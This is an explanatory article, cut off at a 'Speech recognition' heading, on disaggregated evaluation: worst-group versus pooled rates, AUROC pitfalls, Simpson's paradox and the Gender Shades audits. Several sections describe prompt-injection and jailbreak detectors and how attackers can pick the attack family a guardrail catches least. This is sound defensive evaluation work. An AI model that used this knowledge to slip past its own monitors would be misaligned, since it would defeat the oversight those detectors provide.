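# Disaggregated evaluation of AI systems: reporting results by group, attack family and difficulty

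## What disaggregated evaluation is and which error rates it reports

A disaggregated evaluation of an AI system reports results separately for each group of cases, either alongside or instead of one overall figure. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, explain the reason for this with a test set of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%, so a buyer who saw only that figure would probably think well of a system that always fails for group B.

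The 90% is a pooled rate, meaning a rate over all test cases together. The 0% for group B is the worst-group rate, the rate for the group on which the system does worst. The pooled rate correctly measures how often the system succeeds on a population that is nine-tenths A, but it depends on the mix of groups. With 50 cases from each group, the same system would have an accuracy of 50%.

Barocas and colleagues define the practice in terms of groups of people, but others have since used the term more broadly. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply it to results by task domain, product line or user segment. Security researchers do much the same when they report results by type of attack, though they often don't use the term.

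### Counting a detector's errors

A detector is a system that flags inputs, outputs or actions as attacks or as harmful. A guardrail is a detector placed around a language model. Three kinds of attack matter most here. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts for the attacker. A presentation attack shows a sensor a fake, such as a printed face or a moulded fingerprint, so that the system accepts the wrong person.

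*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), for example, tested prompt injection detectors that screen what an AI agent's tools return. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a calendar or a bank account, on someone's behalf. The detector reads each tool output before the agent does, and if it flags the output, the deployment drops it or stops the task. The detector can make two kinds of error. It can miss an attack, such as instructions that an attacker has written into the description of a calendar event. It can also flag a harmless output. PIGuard, a detector released in 2025, gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated. A deployment that dropped that message would have failed the user's task even though there was no attack.

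One of Liu's test sets held 432 injected outputs and 585 benign cases, that is, cases the detector should let through. The larger version of Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the injections when set to flag 1% of the benign outputs. In whole numbers, worked back from those percentages and so approximate in the benign row, that gives:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
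| Attacks | 300 | 132 | 432 |
| Benign cases | 6 | 579 | 585 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 300/432, or 69.4%. Other names for it are true-positive rate and recall.
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is one minus the detection rate: 132/432, or 30.6%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that the detector flags: 6/585, or about 1%.
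- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right: (300 + 579)/1,017, or 86.4%.

Each of the first three uses a single row of the table. Accuracy uses both rows, so it depends on how many attacks the tester included, which makes it a poor guide to a detector. A detector that flagged nothing would get 585 of the 1,017 cases right, an accuracy of 57.5%. PIGuard, also set to flag 1% of benign outputs, caught about 9 of the 432 injections, for an accuracy of 57.8%. The problem is worse in real traffic, which is mostly benign. If one tool output in 100 carried an attack, flagging nothing would be 99% accurate, while Prompt Guard 2, at the rates in the table, would be only 98.7% accurate even though it catches two attacks in three.

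A flag is also less reliable when attacks are rare. Out of 10,000 such outputs, 100 of them attacks, the same detector would flag about 69 attacks and 99 benign outputs, so its false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are false, would be roughly 59%. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with each released model. They recommend that it list the false discovery rate along with the false-positive, false-negative and false omission rates. For a detector, the false omission rate is the share of let-through cases that were really attacks. They want all four reported because people differ over which error matters. In their example, those who run a surveillance system may care most about whom it misses, while those under surveillance may care most about whom it wrongly picks out.

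Unlike these rates, the attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. An attack can get past a detector and still fail because the model refuses or gives a useless answer. In *Beyond AUROC*, a study of jailbreak detectors, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) manually checked 40 model answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful, and found that only 3 met a stricter test of whether anyone could act on them. They therefore treat their detection rates as rates of catching attack prompts and draw no conclusion about harm prevented.

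### Thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors give each case a score and flag the cases that score above a chosen threshold. The threshold determines both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. For example, a detector might score four attacks at 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and five benign cases at 0.85, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.90 catches one of the four attacks and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.55 catches all four attacks but also flags one of the five benign cases. No threshold catches every attack without a false alarm, because one benign case scores higher than three of the attacks.

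The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the ranking without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls, and the area under it is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign case. The four attacks and five benign cases here form 20 pairs. The attack at 0.95 scores higher than all five benign cases, and each of the other three attacks scores higher than four. The attack therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A perfect ranking gives 1, and scores that carry no information give 0.5 on average.

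AUROC does not give the detection rate at a particular false-positive rate. In the example with nine scores, the detector has an AUROC of 0.85, but its detection rate is only 25% if the operator can tolerate no false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues found a far more extreme case on one language model, where a detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for a family of jailbreaks that append a specially optimised string to the request. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 0.2% of them. Like Liu, they therefore want evaluations to report the detection rate at a stated low false-positive rate, with AUROC as a supplement at most.

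At a given threshold, a report by attack family has many detection rates but only one false-positive rate, because benign cases belong to no attack family. To break down the false alarms, a tester has to group the benign cases by some property of their own. The rates can differ widely between these groups. At its default threshold, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of the ordinary business emails in Liu's tests and 30.1% of the benign tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. A team that had measured false alarms only on email would have expected few of them inside an agent.

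### The axes of a breakdown

An axis is a property that testers use to divide cases for reporting, such as skin tone or attack family. Cases that share a value on one axis form a group, and cases that share a value on each of two or more axes form a cell.

The most familiar way to disaggregate results is by people's attributes. According to Barocas and colleagues, race, gender, age, skin tone, facial hair and glasses all affect how well face-analysis systems perform. A group defined by two or more such attributes is called an intersectional group. The best-known example is women with darker skin, because of the 2018 audit Gender Shades.

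Results can also be broken down by conditions of use, which Mitchell and colleagues divide into instrument and environment. A face detector may do worse with one camera lens than with another, and is often less accurate in low light or humid air. These conditions can affect some groups of people more than others. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting reduces the accuracy of face detection more for people with darker skin. A test run only in good light would therefore miss part of the gap between groups.

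Detector results are usually broken down by attack family, a set of attacks that work by the same basic method. Tehabsim and colleagues used twelve families of jailbreak. Some add a string to the end of the request, some split the request into innocent-looking parts, and some phrase it persuasively. Attacks can also differ by goal. Liu separates injections that make an agent take a consequential action, such as sending money, from those that give it an unrelated task and those that change how it answers the user's own question.

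Difficulty is harder to define because the word has two senses. An attack may be hard to mount, because it takes skill, time or money, or it may be hard to detect. An attack can be hard in one sense and easy in the other, so a report that grades attacks as "easy" and "hard" has to specify which sense applies.

Two other axes are language and the topic of harm a request seeks help with, such as weapons, fraud or self-harm. Splitting results by language can leave too little data for each one. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) draws its questions from a database of grammatical features that has only a few entries for many languages, so its accuracy figures for single languages are unstable. The paper therefore mainly compares six classes of language, graded by how much digital support they have.

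Axes can overlap. One of the twelve jailbreak families consists of requests translated into Zulu. A low detection rate on it could mean that the detector misses attacks disguised by translation, that it handles Zulu poorly, or both. Separating these explanations would require testing harmless Zulu prompts and prompts in other languages.

### Medicine and security testing

The practice has two roots, and the older one, reporting by groups of people, comes from medicine. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule requiring companies seeking approval for a drug to present data on its effectiveness and safety by gender, age and race. Earlier guidance had asked for such analyses, but the agency had found that in about half of cases companies were not doing them consistently. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998) covers only data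 already collected and sets no minimum number of patients from any group. One commenter called the proposal close to meaningless for that reason. Another feared that dividing the data would produce differences that were not real. Both complaints apply equally to AI evaluations. The requirement is still in force in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Fairness researchers took the idea from medicine. Both Mitchell and colleagues and Barocas and colleagues cite the FDA rule as a precedent for breaking down a model's results.

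Computer security researchers began breaking down results by attack type independently. In 1998 the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a blind test of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for break-ins. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues reported the results for four categories of attack in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. The best system caught almost 97% of probes, which scan a network for weak points. Every system caught less than 35% of the attacks that give an outsider access to a machine, which are much more serious than probes.

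The worst group matters for different reasons in the two traditions. When the groups are demographic, the concern is that the same people bear the errors every time, because a person with darker skin cannot switch groups to get better service. Attackers can switch, so if group B in the 90/10 example were an attack family, anyone who learned of the gap would use B from then on, and the 90% would soon no longer describe what happens in practice.

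### What each kind of evidence can establish

Audits of systems already on the market can show that a particular system, at a particular date, did worse for one group than for another. They seldom show why, because outsiders can usually see only inputs and outputs, and differences in hairstyle may explain an apparent gap between men and women. Barocas and colleagues regard most of the well-known examples as exploratory, meaning that they raise a suspicion which a more tightly designed test would have to confirm. Laboratory tests allow a fair comparison because they put many systems through the same attacks, but the conditions are artificial. For example, software simulated most of the office workers who generated traffic on the 1998 network. Controlled experiments come closest to showing causes. Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, replaced some of one detector's reference examples, kept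 the rest of the set-up fixed, and measured how detection changed for each attack family.

Statistical studies examine how far to trust a figure based on few cases. In the simplest estimates that Kawano and colleagues consider, the variance of a group's figure is inversely proportional to its number of graded cases, so a group with a quarter as many cases has about twice the margin of error. Interviews with practitioners can show which breakdowns teams attempt and what gets in their way, but not how well any system performs. Developers' published reports show what they chose to disclose, so a reader cannot tell whether a developer never ran a missing breakdown or left it out because the results were unfavorable.

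Even a precisely measured gap does not prove that a model is unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible predictor will often perform differently across groups because the groups differ. Suppose a model predicts a disease from a blood test. In one group nearly everyone has a clearly high or low reading, and in another most readings fall in the middle, where the disease is about as likely as not. Even the best model would be less accurate for the second group. Pfohl and colleagues add that if the test data are a skewed sample of the population, the breakdown may be invalid unless the evaluator can state how the skew arose. Their caution seems to have less force for attack families, because if a detector misses nine in ten attacks of some family, those attacks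 get through whatever the reason.

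## The mathematics of how an average hides a failing group

### The pooled rate as a weighted mean

A pooled rate is a weighted mean of the group rates, in which each group's weight is its share of the test set. If there are n groups, and group i holds a share wᵢ of the cases and has a rate of rᵢ, the pooled rate P is

P = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Multiplying a group's share by its rate gives that group's successes as a fraction of the whole test set. Adding up those fractions gives all the successes over all the cases, which is the pooled rate. As an example, take a detector that faces 500 attacks from five families:

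| Family | Attacks | Share of test set | Detected | Detection rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40% | 196 | 98% | 39.2 points |
| 2 | 150 | 30% | 144 | 96% | 28.8 points |
| 3 | 100 | 20% | 95 | 95% | 19.0 points |
| 4 | 40 | 8% | 36 | 90% | 7.2 points |
| 5 | 10 | 2% | 1 | 10% | 0.2 points |
| All | 500 | 100% | 472 | 94.4% | 94.4 points |

The detector misses nine of the ten attacks in family 5, but its pooled detection rate is still 94.4%. Family 5 is 2% of the test set, so it can change the pooled rate by at most 2 percentage points. Catching all ten attacks would have raised the rate to 96.2%, and few buyers would see much difference between a 94% detector and a 96% one.

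A reader who has only the pooled rate P and each family's share of the cases can work out the lowest detection rate each family could have. The misses in one family cannot exceed all the misses in the test, so a family with share w must have a detection rate of at least 1 − (1 − P)/w. Here the detector missed 5.6% of all attacks, so Family 3, with a fifth of the cases, must have a rate of at least 72%, while Family 4's could be as low as 30%. For any family with 5.6% of the cases or less, the pooled rate is compatible with a detector that misses every attack in that family, even if the family's true rate is high.

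Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, found such a group when testing a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. The model classified only 5% of the group's 738 images correctly. The group made up about 1% of the 68,496 test images, so classifying all of its images correctly would have raised overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

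### What each average assumes about the attacks

The detector would catch 94.4% of real attacks if they came in the same proportions as the test attacks. With the same family rates, it would catch 77.8% (their unweighted mean) if attacks came equally from all five families, and 10% (the lowest rate) if every attack came from family 5. Out of 1,000 attacks, 56 would get through on the test mix, 222 on the even mix, and 900 if attackers used only family 5.

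The test mix often bears little relation to real attacks, since a family may have 200 cases only because someone had published 200 examples. The even mix avoids that problem, and adding another thousand cases of family 1 would leave its mean at about 77.8%. But its mean depends on how the tester divides attacks into families. Splitting family 1 into four variants, each with a rate of 98%, would raise the unweighted mean to 85.4% with no change to the detector. In practice, three of the twelve jailbreak families that Tehabsim and colleagues average over use the same persuasive rewording of requests and differ only in which language model did the rewording, so that method has three times the weight of any other.

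Neither mix accounts for attackers who choose their method according to what works. If attackers draw a share qᵢ of their attacks from family i, the overall detection rate is q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ. This weighted mean can't fall below the smallest rᵢ, and attackers reach that minimum by using only the family detected least often. The minimum is therefore the detection rate against an attacker who knows which family that is, can use it, and wants above all to avoid detection.

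This also changes which improvements are worth making. Raising family 1 from 98% to 100% adds 0.8 points to the pooled rate, and so does raising family 5 from 10% to 50%. Against an attacker who chooses freely, the first improvement doesn't help, while the second cuts successful evasions from 90% to 50%. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar split in how best to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. When the danger comes from chance, the best policy is to spend where the money does the most good overall, but when it comes from an adversary, it is to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

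An average can be just as misleading about an attack as about a defence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) considers attacks that guess whether a person's record was in a model's training data. One hypothetical attack is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Another is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

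### When the minimum is too pessimistic

The minimum depends on two assumptions about the attacker, and either can be wrong. Many attackers do not know which family is weak. Tehabsim and colleagues assume an attacker who submits published jailbreaks without tuning them against the detector. Against such attackers, the detection rate depends on which published attacks are popular, and could be close to any of the three averages.

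Attackers may not stay ignorant for long, though. If they can see which attempts get through, an attacker who makes one attempt from each of the five families has about a 72% chance of seeing only the family 5 attempt succeed (treating the attempts as independent). Attackers may also share what they learn. The minimum therefore seems a fair guide to how a detector will perform some time after its release, even if it understates performance in the first week.

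The other assumption is that the attacker can afford to use the weak family. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that protecting against every possible attack makes sense in high-assurance settings but not against ordinary online crime for money. Criminals who target internet users in bulk have costs and must expect a profit, so a method is useful to them only if it scales. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose security depends on a dog's name. Learning that name might open the occasional account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

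Some invented prices show how this could work for the five families. Suppose each successful attack earns $20, and an attempt costs one cent in family 1 and $50 of skilled labour in family 5. An attempt from family 1 brings in 40 cents on average, because 2% get through. An attempt from family 5 brings in $18 on average, which leaves a loss of $32 after labour. A criminal seeking profit would use family 1, where the detector performs best, so the relevant detection rate would be 98%. An attacker with one chance at a much larger prize would still pay for family 5.

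Most systems probably face a mixture of such people. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models a government that must divide its defences without assuming that the attacker is strategic. The same idea gives a range of detection rates for the detector. If a tenth of attacks come from people who know and use family 5, and the rest follow the test mix, the detection rate is 0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 10%, or 86.0%. If half do, it is 52.2%. The fraction of informed attackers is usually a guess, so it might be better to report the result for several fractions than for one. Where a single successful attack would be catastrophic, the minimum detection rate still seems the right figure to plan for.

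### Simpson's paradox

Differences in the mix can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Here two detectors face different test sets of 1,000 attacks each, and "easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard to detect:

| | Easy attacks | Hard attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 855 of 900 (95%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 895 of 1,000 (89.5%) |
| Detector 2 | 291 of 300 (97%) | 350 of 700 (50%) | 641 of 1,000 (64.1%) |

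Detector 2 catches a larger share of both easy and hard attacks than detector 1, but its pooled rate is 25 points lower because 70% of its test attacks were hard, compared with 10% for detector 1. On a test set with equal numbers of easy and hard attacks, detector 1 would catch 67.5% and detector 2 would catch 73.5%.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by E. H. Simpson, although others had described it half a century earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains when it can happen. A pooled rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so a reversal requires the two systems' ranges to overlap. The ranges overlap here because detector 1's rate on easy attacks (95%) is above detector 2's rate on hard ones (50%). If detector 2 had done better on hard attacks than detector 1 did on easy ones, detector 1 could not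 have come out ahead with any choice of test sets.

A reversal also requires the two systems to face different mixes. When both run on the same cases, the weights are equal, and the difference between the pooled rates is

w₁(b₁ − a₁) + w₂(b₂ − a₂) + … + wₙ(bₙ − aₙ)

where a and b are the group rates of the two systems. If the second system is better in every group, every bracket is positive and so is the sum. Running both detectors on one test set therefore rules out the paradox, though not the problem of the small failing family.

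According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulations suggest that reversals occur in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. Vendors do not choose their test sets at random, so this figure offers little reassurance about detectors. A reversal can also occur in one detector's results over time. If its developer improves it on both easy and hard attacks while the attacks in its traffic become harder, its monthly detection rate can fall.

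The best-known real example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications. The university had admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, which meant 277 fewer women than if sex had made no difference to admission across the campus as a whole. But each department made its own decisions, and the researchers could not find the departments responsible for the gap. Of the 85 departments they could test, four had a statistically significant bias against women and six had one against men.

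This happened because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English and 2% in mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues compare the departments to a net with two sizes of mesh. If all the fish are the same size, but the females try to swim through the small mesh and the males through the large one, only males will get through. When the researchers calculated the expected number of women admitted department by department, they found that the university had admitted about 60 more than expected.

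*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) corrects for the mix more simply. It averages each sex's admission rates across six large departments, weighting each department by its total number of applicants of both sexes. This gives 39% for men and 43% for women. The same method works for detectors whose vendors tested them on different mixes, as long as both vendors report the rate for each family and define that rate the same way.

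The corrected averages also have limits. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that the men and women who applied to a department were equally qualified. They also point out that strong biases in opposite directions in different departments could cancel out, giving a campus-wide figure of zero. Giving every system the same weights makes a comparison fair, but the result is still an average and can hide a failing group.

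### Why a high AUROC can go with no detection

AUROC involves no threshold, but it is an average too. Because all the families share the same benign cases, the pooled AUROC is w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ, where wᵢ is family i's share of the attacks and Aᵢ is its AUROC. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove this in a general form. If four families had an AUROC of 0.99 and a fifth, with 2% of the attacks, had an AUROC of 0.50, the pooled figure would be 0.98.

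Reporting AUROC family by family solves that problem but leaves another, because a deployed detector uses one threshold for everything. It cannot have a separate threshold for each family, since it does not know which family an input belongs to, or whether the input is an attack at all. A family's detection rate then depends on how many of its scores lie above that one threshold. The following scores, for 1,000 benign cases and two families of 100 attacks each, show how much this can differ between families with the same AUROC:

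| Score | Benign cases | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 to 0.60 | 630 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 1,000 benign cases have low scores, but 70 score above 0.65. In family A, 90 attacks score above every benign case, and the other 10 look harmless, scoring above only 300. All 100 attacks in family B fall in a narrow band above 930 of the benign cases and below the other 70. Both families have an AUROC of exactly 0.93, because the attack scores higher in 93,000 of the 100,000 attack-benign pairs in each family (90 × 1,000 + 10 × 300 for A, and 100 × 930 for B).

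An operator who can accept a false-positive rate of 5% sets the threshold at 0.70. The detector then catches 90% of family A and none of family B. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would catch all of B and raise the false-positive rate to 7%. That might be a good trade, but nobody could tell from the two AUROCs that it was possible. Tehabsim and colleagues measured such gaps in real jailbreak detectors.

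The worst case is more extreme than this example. At a false-positive rate of f, a family can have an AUROC as high as 1 − f while the detector catches none of it, because every attack can score just below the threshold but above all the benign cases that also fall below it. This limit is 0.95 at a false-positive rate of 5% and 0.99 at 1%. Above the limit, an AUROC of A guarantees a detection rate of at least 1 − (1 − A)/f. An AUROC of 0.96 therefore guarantees only 20% detection at a false-positive rate of 5%, and none at 1%. The same formula applies to a small family in a pooled rate, with the family's share in place of f, because the range of false-positive rates that the operator can accept is a small part of what AUROC averages over.

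Carlini and colleagues object to AUROC for this reason. More than half of its value comes from false-positive rates above 50%, which no practical attack or detector could use. Like Tehabsim and colleagues, they want the detection rate reported at a low false-positive rate, but they also recommend showing the whole curve on a logarithmic scale. The detection rate at a single threshold can change a lot with a few benign scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compromises by using the area under the curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with that axis on a logarithmic scale so that the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. Scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1, this measure gives 0.90 for family A and 0.08 for family B. It would show that something was wrong with B, but an operator would still need the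 detection rate at the actual threshold.

Comparing AUROCs becomes harder when each group has its own benign cases, as with prompts in different languages, because the pooled AUROC then also includes pairs made of an attack from one group and a benign case from another. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give an example with six cases. One group has positive cases (the equivalent of attacks) scored 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative case scored 0.4. The other has a positive case scored 0.6 and negative cases scored 0.7 and 0.3. Only four of the nine positive-negative pairs fall within a group. The pooled AUROC is 8/9, or 0.889, but the second group's own AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

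Conversely, a model can rank people well within each group but badly between groups. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Its AUROC was 0.74 for Black people and 0.70 for white people, so it appeared to serve Black people slightly better. But when a Black person who did not reoffend was compared with a white person who reoffended violently, the model ranked the Black person as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the person who did not reoffend as safer 81% of the time. Similarly, a detector could work well within English and within Zulu but score harmless Zulu prompts above English attacks. A shared threshold would then fail for at least one of the languages.

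*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) identifies another reason why such comparisons mislead. Each group's AUROC is an average over cutoffs that gives more weight to those where the group's own scores are concentrated, so the weights differ between groups. A court that detained everyone with a risk score above 7 would be using only one cutoff. The paper recommends using the same weights for both groups, and the natural choice is to compare them at the cutoff in use.

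### Figures that might replace the mean

Evaluators who want one number that reacts to a failing group have three candidates besides the minimum. The largest gap is the best group's rate minus the worst group's, which Bissoto and colleagues use under the name "performance gap". The ratio to the best group divides the worst rate by the best. The harmonic mean is the number of groups divided by the sum of 1/rᵢ, and low rates pull it down much more than they pull down an ordinary mean. The table gives all four, with the unweighted mean, for the five-family detector and three others:

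| Family detection rates | Mean | Minimum | Harmonic mean | Largest gap | Ratio to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 96%, 95%, 90%, 10% | 77.8% | 10% | 35.1% | 88 points | 0.10 |
| 98%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 27.6% | 10% | 12.2% | 88 points | 0.10 |
| 10% in all five | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 35% in all five | 35% | 35% | 35% | 0 points | 1.00 |

The minimum is the same for the first three detectors, although one fails on a single family and another fails on everything. The minimum also tends to come from the group with the least data, and the 10% in the example comes from only ten attacks. Bickel and colleagues faced a similar problem at Berkeley. The department with the strongest bias against women had a result that chance alone would produce only 69 times in 100,000. But they had picked it as the most extreme of 85 departments, and chance would produce at least one result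 that extreme among the 85 about 57 times in 1,000.

The minimum also depends on how finely the tester divides the attacks into groups. Each family's rate is an average over attacks, and an attacker who finds one of the four attacks that got through in family 4 may be able to use it repeatedly. If each attack is its own group, the minimum is zero for any detector that misses an attack.

The gap and the ratio are worse choices for security, because a detector that misses 90% of the attacks in every family gets a perfect score on both. They measure equality between groups, which is a reasonable goal when the groups are people, but even then a developer could close the gap by making the system worse for the best group. The ratio also depends on whether one divides success rates or error rates. Detection rates of 99% and 95% have a ratio of 0.96, which looks nearly equal, but the miss rates are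 1% and 5%, so attacks from the worse family get through five times as often.

The harmonic mean distinguishes one failing family from four, and it is low for a detector that does badly on every family. It equals the detection rate when attackers use each family in inverse proportion to how often the detector catches it. In the five-family example, they would draw about 70% of their attacks from family 5, but there is no particular reason to think real attackers behave this way. A harmonic mean of 35% could come from one family at 10% or from all five at 35%, and those two detectors need very different repairs. If a detector misses every attack in one family, its harmonic mean is zero, however well it does on the others.

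None of the four figures identifies the family that fails, or shows how many cases it had or how much harm its attacks could do. Readers can calculate all four from each family's rate and number of cases, but they cannot work out the family rates from the four figures. If an evaluator has room for only two figures, the most useful pair is probably the pooled rate and the worst family's rate, with that family's name and number of cases, provided the evaluator also states the mix behind the pooled rate.

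## Audits of deployed systems by demographic group

Outside auditors have found many of the failures that averages hide by running test cases through commercial products and recording the outputs. The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three products that predict a person's gender from a photograph and reported the errors by gender, by skin tone and by both together.

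### How Gender Shades built its test set

Existing collections of face photographs had too few darker-skinned women to measure error rates for that group reliably. IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, contained 500 people, of whom only 4.4% (about 22) were darker-skinned women. One extra mistake in a group that small changes its error rate by more than four percentage points. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of Adience, a benchmark made for gender classification.

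Buolamwini and Gebru collected the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high proportion of women, and the African and Nordic populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin tones. Legislators' photographs are also publicly available.

"Gender Shades" labelled skin type instead of race because people of one race can have very different skin tones, and because racial categories vary from country to country. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types. Three annotators labelled every photograph, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The paper then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", partly because a judgement from a photograph can easily be off by one type. The annotators labelled gender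 from names, titles and appearance, using only two categories because the products returned only "male" or "female". The published percentages imply that the dataset contained 271 darker women, 318 darker men, 296 lighter women and 385 lighter men.

The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and the tests took place in April and May 2017. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on an existing benchmark.

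### What the single-axis tables missed

The error rates were as follows:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
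| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

These figures appear to be the share of each group's faces that the product got wrong, because their average, weighted by group size, equals the overall error rate. The paper instead defines them as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" or "male" labels that are wrong.

IBM's error rate for darker women was 34.7%, which is very poor for a two-way choice, where random guessing would be wrong half the time. Breaking results down by gender or skin tone alone does not show how high the error rate is for darker women. Microsoft's error rates for women and for people with darker skin were both below 13%, but its rate for darker women was 20.8%. These rates are also higher than the separate effects of gender and skin tone added together. Microsoft's error rate was 0% for lighter men, 1.7% for lighter women and 6.0% for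 darker men, so adding the two effects would predict 7.7% for darker women. The same calculation for IBM predicts 18.8%.

Reporting results along a single axis can also lead developers to the wrong fix. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker skin and 4.7% on lighter skin, but almost all of its errors on darker skin were on women. It misclassified about 93 of the 271 darker-skinned women and only about 2 of the 318 darker-skinned men, a slightly lower rate than for lighter-skinned men. If a developer responded by collecting equal numbers of photographs of darker-skinned men and women, half of the effort would go to a group with almost no errors.

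A careful reader could have worked out much of this from the two single-axis tables. Microsoft's product misclassified about 61 women and 5 people with lighter skin, so at least 56 of the 61 women must have had darker skin. But the reader would also need the number of darker-skinned women, and the method works only because the product made so few errors on lighter-skinned faces.

Photograph quality could have explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African legislators, whose portraits were of comparable quality and who had the widest range of skin types. The error rates for darker women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, and no other group's error rate exceeded 5.7% for any product. The subset had only about 27 lighter women,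 so the low error rates for that group are not very informative. It had about 154 darker women, and their higher error rates are hard to attribute to poor photographs.

### What the companies changed

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products on the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The three companies in the first audit had all released updates within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini report that these companies' error rates for darker women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The largest fall must have been at Face++ or IBM, because Microsoft's rate started at 20.8%. A fall of that size would have left an error rate of about 4%.

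Overall error at the three companies fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon's product had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker women, while Kairos's had rates of 6.60% and 22.50%. Darker women made up 21.3% of the photographs, so they would account for about three-quarters of each product's errors.

The comparison suggests that publicity prompted the audited companies to act, but it was not a controlled experiment. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier result on this test, so nobody can say how much they had improved in the meantime. The photographs were also available for download, so a company could have tuned its product to official portraits without doing as well on other pictures. The retest does show that most of the original gap was avoidable with technology available at the time.

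### Speech recognition

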